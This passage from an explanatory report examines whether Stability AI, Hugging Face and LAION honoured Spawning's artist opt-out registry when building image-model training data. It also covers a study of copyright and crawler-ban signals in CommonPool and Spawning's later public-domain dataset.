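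To verify the claim, an outsider would need the addresses of the training images and a copy of the registry from the time of the check. In their main text, Esser and colleagues identify the dataset only as "our large-scale image dataset". Spawning could have compared the two lists if Stability AI had shared its own, but Spawning doesn't claim to have done this.

Artists can't easily test the finished model either by trying to make it reproduce an opted-out picture. A failure would prove little, because Stability AI removed duplicates partly to stop the model from reproducing its training images. Even if the artist succeeded, Stability AI might have kept its promise, since the model could have trained on a copy from an address that nobody had registered.

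In smaller experiments, the same researchers also compared 61 ways of training a model on two public datasets. One was Conceptual 12M, a larger relative of Conceptual Captions, in which the Hub scan had found many opt-outs. The researchers' account of these experiments doesn't mention checking for opt-outs. The promise may not have applied to these test models, since it concerned releases of Stable Diffusion.

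Stability AI was much more open about the training data for a small language model it released around the same time. *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (Bellagente, Tow and colleagues, 2024) lists every dataset used. Most came from the Hub, and one was a collection of stories from a fan fiction site. The researchers required datasets "compatible with commercial usage", but they describe no filter for opt-outs. The promise to artists did not cover this model, but a similar list for Stable Diffusion 3 would have let outsiders begin to check Spawning's statement.

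### Hugging Face's own model

Hugging Face's case is better documented. In *OBELICS*, Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) describe how they used Common Crawl's archives to build a dataset of 141 million web pages and the 353 million images on them. They extracted 3.6 billion image links, downloaded about 2 billion of the images, discarded poor material, and then used the Spawning API to remove every image whose creator had opted out.

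The team had therefore already copied the opted-out images when it removed them. Spawning recommends checking for opt-outs just before the download. The late check still kept the images out of the published dataset, which contains links and text. The researchers don't say how many opt-outs they removed, and readers can't work it out from the totals because the researchers removed duplicates and pornography at the same stage.

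According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for OBELICS*, the team removed individual opted-out images but forgot to remove whole web pages that had been opted out. In July 2023 it put the share of such pages at 4.25 per cent, though the row counts on the same card imply about 6.4 million pages, or 4.5 per cent. Hugging Face published a corrected version but left the original as the default, so developers who don't request the corrected version by name still get the opted-out pages. Hugging Face advises users to check every page against the Spawning API regularly.

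Hugging Face used OBELICS and about 1.1 billion images from LAION to train IDEFICS, an 80-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text and outputs text. According to the model card, the team "removed the opted-out images using the Spawning API" from the LAION data, which is very close to the use Spawning had in mind.

Outsiders can check part of this account because the links in OBELICS are public. But the registry has grown since 2023, so checking the links against it today would probably also turn up opt-outs added after the team's check. To find out whether the team missed any, outsiders would need a copy of the registry from 2023.

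Opted-out images may also have influenced IDEFICS indirectly. The main model card, *idefics 80b*, lists two existing models that Hugging Face used to build IDEFICS. One is an image model that LAION had trained on LAION-2B. Hugging Face used it to turn pictures into numbers and did not retrain it. The image model appears to date from September 2022, the month Spawning launched, which would have been too early for anyone to remove registered works from its training data. Hugging Face filtered the data it added, but this could not remove anything the older model had already learned from opted-out images.

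### The search for other users

There seems to be no public example of a developer filtering a Hub dataset because of its opt-out report. OBELICS doesn't count, because its makers built a new dataset and worked for the company that displayed the report. The lack of examples is weak evidence that nobody did it, since developers often say little about how they prepare data, and those who used Data Diligence had no duty to announce it. Spawning should know more, because its documentation says that bulk checks with the package require a key from the company, but it doesn't appear to have published a list of users.

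Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at Hugging Face, surveyed the Hub's consent practices in April 2025. In *Consent by Design*, she describes the Spawning API as part of the company's ecosystem, but names no developer who had filtered data with it and does not mention OBELICS. She gives more space to two projects that handle opt-outs without Spawning:

- The makers of The Stack, a 67-terabyte dataset of computer code, let programmers search for their own work and ask for its removal from future versions.
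- The makers of FineWeb, a large dataset of web text, provided a form for removal requests based on copyright or privacy, and acted on many of them.

In these projects, the dataset's maintainers remove the work once, and everyone who uses the next version benefits. Spawning's approach relies on each developer to repeat the removal. Pistilli favours this variety and writes that the Hub's ethical standards emerge from practice "rather than top-down policies". That fits Hugging Face's decision to show people the opt-outs without requiring them to act on them.

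Developers can also use a Hub dataset without seeing its page. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes loading a LAION dataset from the Hub through Hugging Face's software library and sampling 10,000 images with captions. The researchers tested whether links still worked, but they list no check for opt-outs. They were studying existing image generators, so artists' refusals of training may not have applied, but a developer could load the same links for training the same way.

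### LAION-5B withdrawn and replaced

LAION had already withdrawn the original LAION-5B in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse images. In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Working with child protection organisations, it had compared the dataset with their lists of known links and image fingerprints, and removed 2,236 links.

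The new version gave LAION a chance to remove the opt-outs too. According to *U Can't Gen This?* (2024), a survey of ways to protect creative work from AI training, LAION had agreed to remove images on Spawning's opt-out lists from its dataset. But the 2,236 links it removed all matched the child protection lists, and Spawning had announced 80 million opt-outs from LAION-5B. LAION might have removed those separately, but there seems to be no public evidence that it did.

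LAION has generally left such decisions to the people who use its data. LAION's *Questions, answered* describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet". On that view, researchers should check for opt-outs when they download the images, as Spawning also argues. But LAION showed in its safety revision that it could remove links from the index when it had a strong enough reason. If it had also removed the opted-out links, developers who started from the new version would have avoided them without needing to know about Spawning.

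### How many refusals a dataset can contain

In November 2025, Lee and Hong published the figures behind their finding that owners refuse in many ways. They studied CommonPool, the collection of links and captions central to DataComp. It comes from the same web archive as LAION-5B, and the two datasets overlap substantially. By July 2025, people had downloaded CommonPool from the Hub more than two million times.

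The researchers worked with two samples, of 12.8 million and 128 million links, and kept only those with English captions and images they could still download. They searched captions, metadata and text inside the images for copyright notices, looked for watermarks, and read the terms and robots.txt files of the 50 domains that supplied the most images.

| Signal | Images examined | Share with the signal |
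|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice or metadata field | 47.7 million | 2.6% |
| Watermark | 955, checked by hand | 11% |
| Website terms that ban scraping | 2.1 million from the top 50 domains | 60% |
| Complete ban on OpenAI's crawler in robots.txt | 578,498 from sites whose file names that crawler | 93% |

Scaled up to all of CommonPool, the first row implies about 122 million images with a copyright notice or field. None of these signals is quite the same as an opt-out. A photographer may add a watermark to deter people from reposting a picture and have no view on AI, and most of the terms that ban scraping don't mention AI. The bans on OpenAI's crawler are better evidence of objections to AI, but they come from whoever runs the server, who may not own the pictures.

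The robots.txt results also qualify Stability AI's statement to Congress that the datasets behind Stable Diffusion respected such files. Lee and Hong found about 353,000 images on sites whose files now name Common Crawl's crawler, and 89 per cent of those images were on sites that ban it completely. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so the researchers suspect that site owners added the bans after it had copied their pages, which is the problem Spawning describes.

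They did not compare CommonPool with the registry, so their study cannot show how many of these owners had also registered with Spawning. It does suggest that domain registration can miss many images, because it leaves out files stored on other companies' servers. About 46 per cent of the images from the top 50 domains were on servers run by web hosts or content delivery networks.

Lee and Hong also criticise Spawning directly. Like Newton-Rex, they prefer an opt-in system, because many owners don't know that anyone is collecting their work. They add that developers who download a finished table of links may assume its compilers have already dealt with consent. The opt-out report on the Hub could correct that assumption for developers who open the page.

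### The registry in 2026 and the turn to public domain images

The datalicenses.pages.dev catalogue listed the registry's public website as under maintenance in the spring of 2026, and it is unclear whether the site has reopened since. The last development in the catalogue's entry is Spawning's launch of the Face Reveal feature on Have I Been Trained? in September 2025. The Spawning API could have kept working while the site was down, because developers reach it separately, but there is no good public evidence either way.

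By then, Spawning had also been working for some time on training data that would need no opt-outs. In 2024 it launched Source.Plus, the image library that Meyer discussed with TechCrunch, and released Public Domain 12M on the Hub. Spawning's post about the dataset lists problems with scraped datasets besides the lack of consent. Websites pay for the traffic each time a developer downloads their images. Links break and images change, so two teams that use the same list of links may train on different images and can't fairly compare their methods.

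Public domain images have no copyright owner who could refuse, so developers don't have to check for opt-outs. But Public Domain 12M is small, with only about 0.2 per cent as many images as LAION-5B has links. It could plausibly replace Conceptual 12M in experiments like those at Stability AI, which needed a fixed set of roughly that size. A developer who wanted two billion images, the number used to train the early versions of Stable Diffusion, would still have to find nearly all of them elsewhere.

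In June 2026, Spawning's Hub page showed about 1,480 recent downloads of Public Domain 12M. The company had not updated any of its five datasets there since July 2025. The download count doesn't show how many people trained a model on the images, or whether any of them used the dataset instead of a scraped one.
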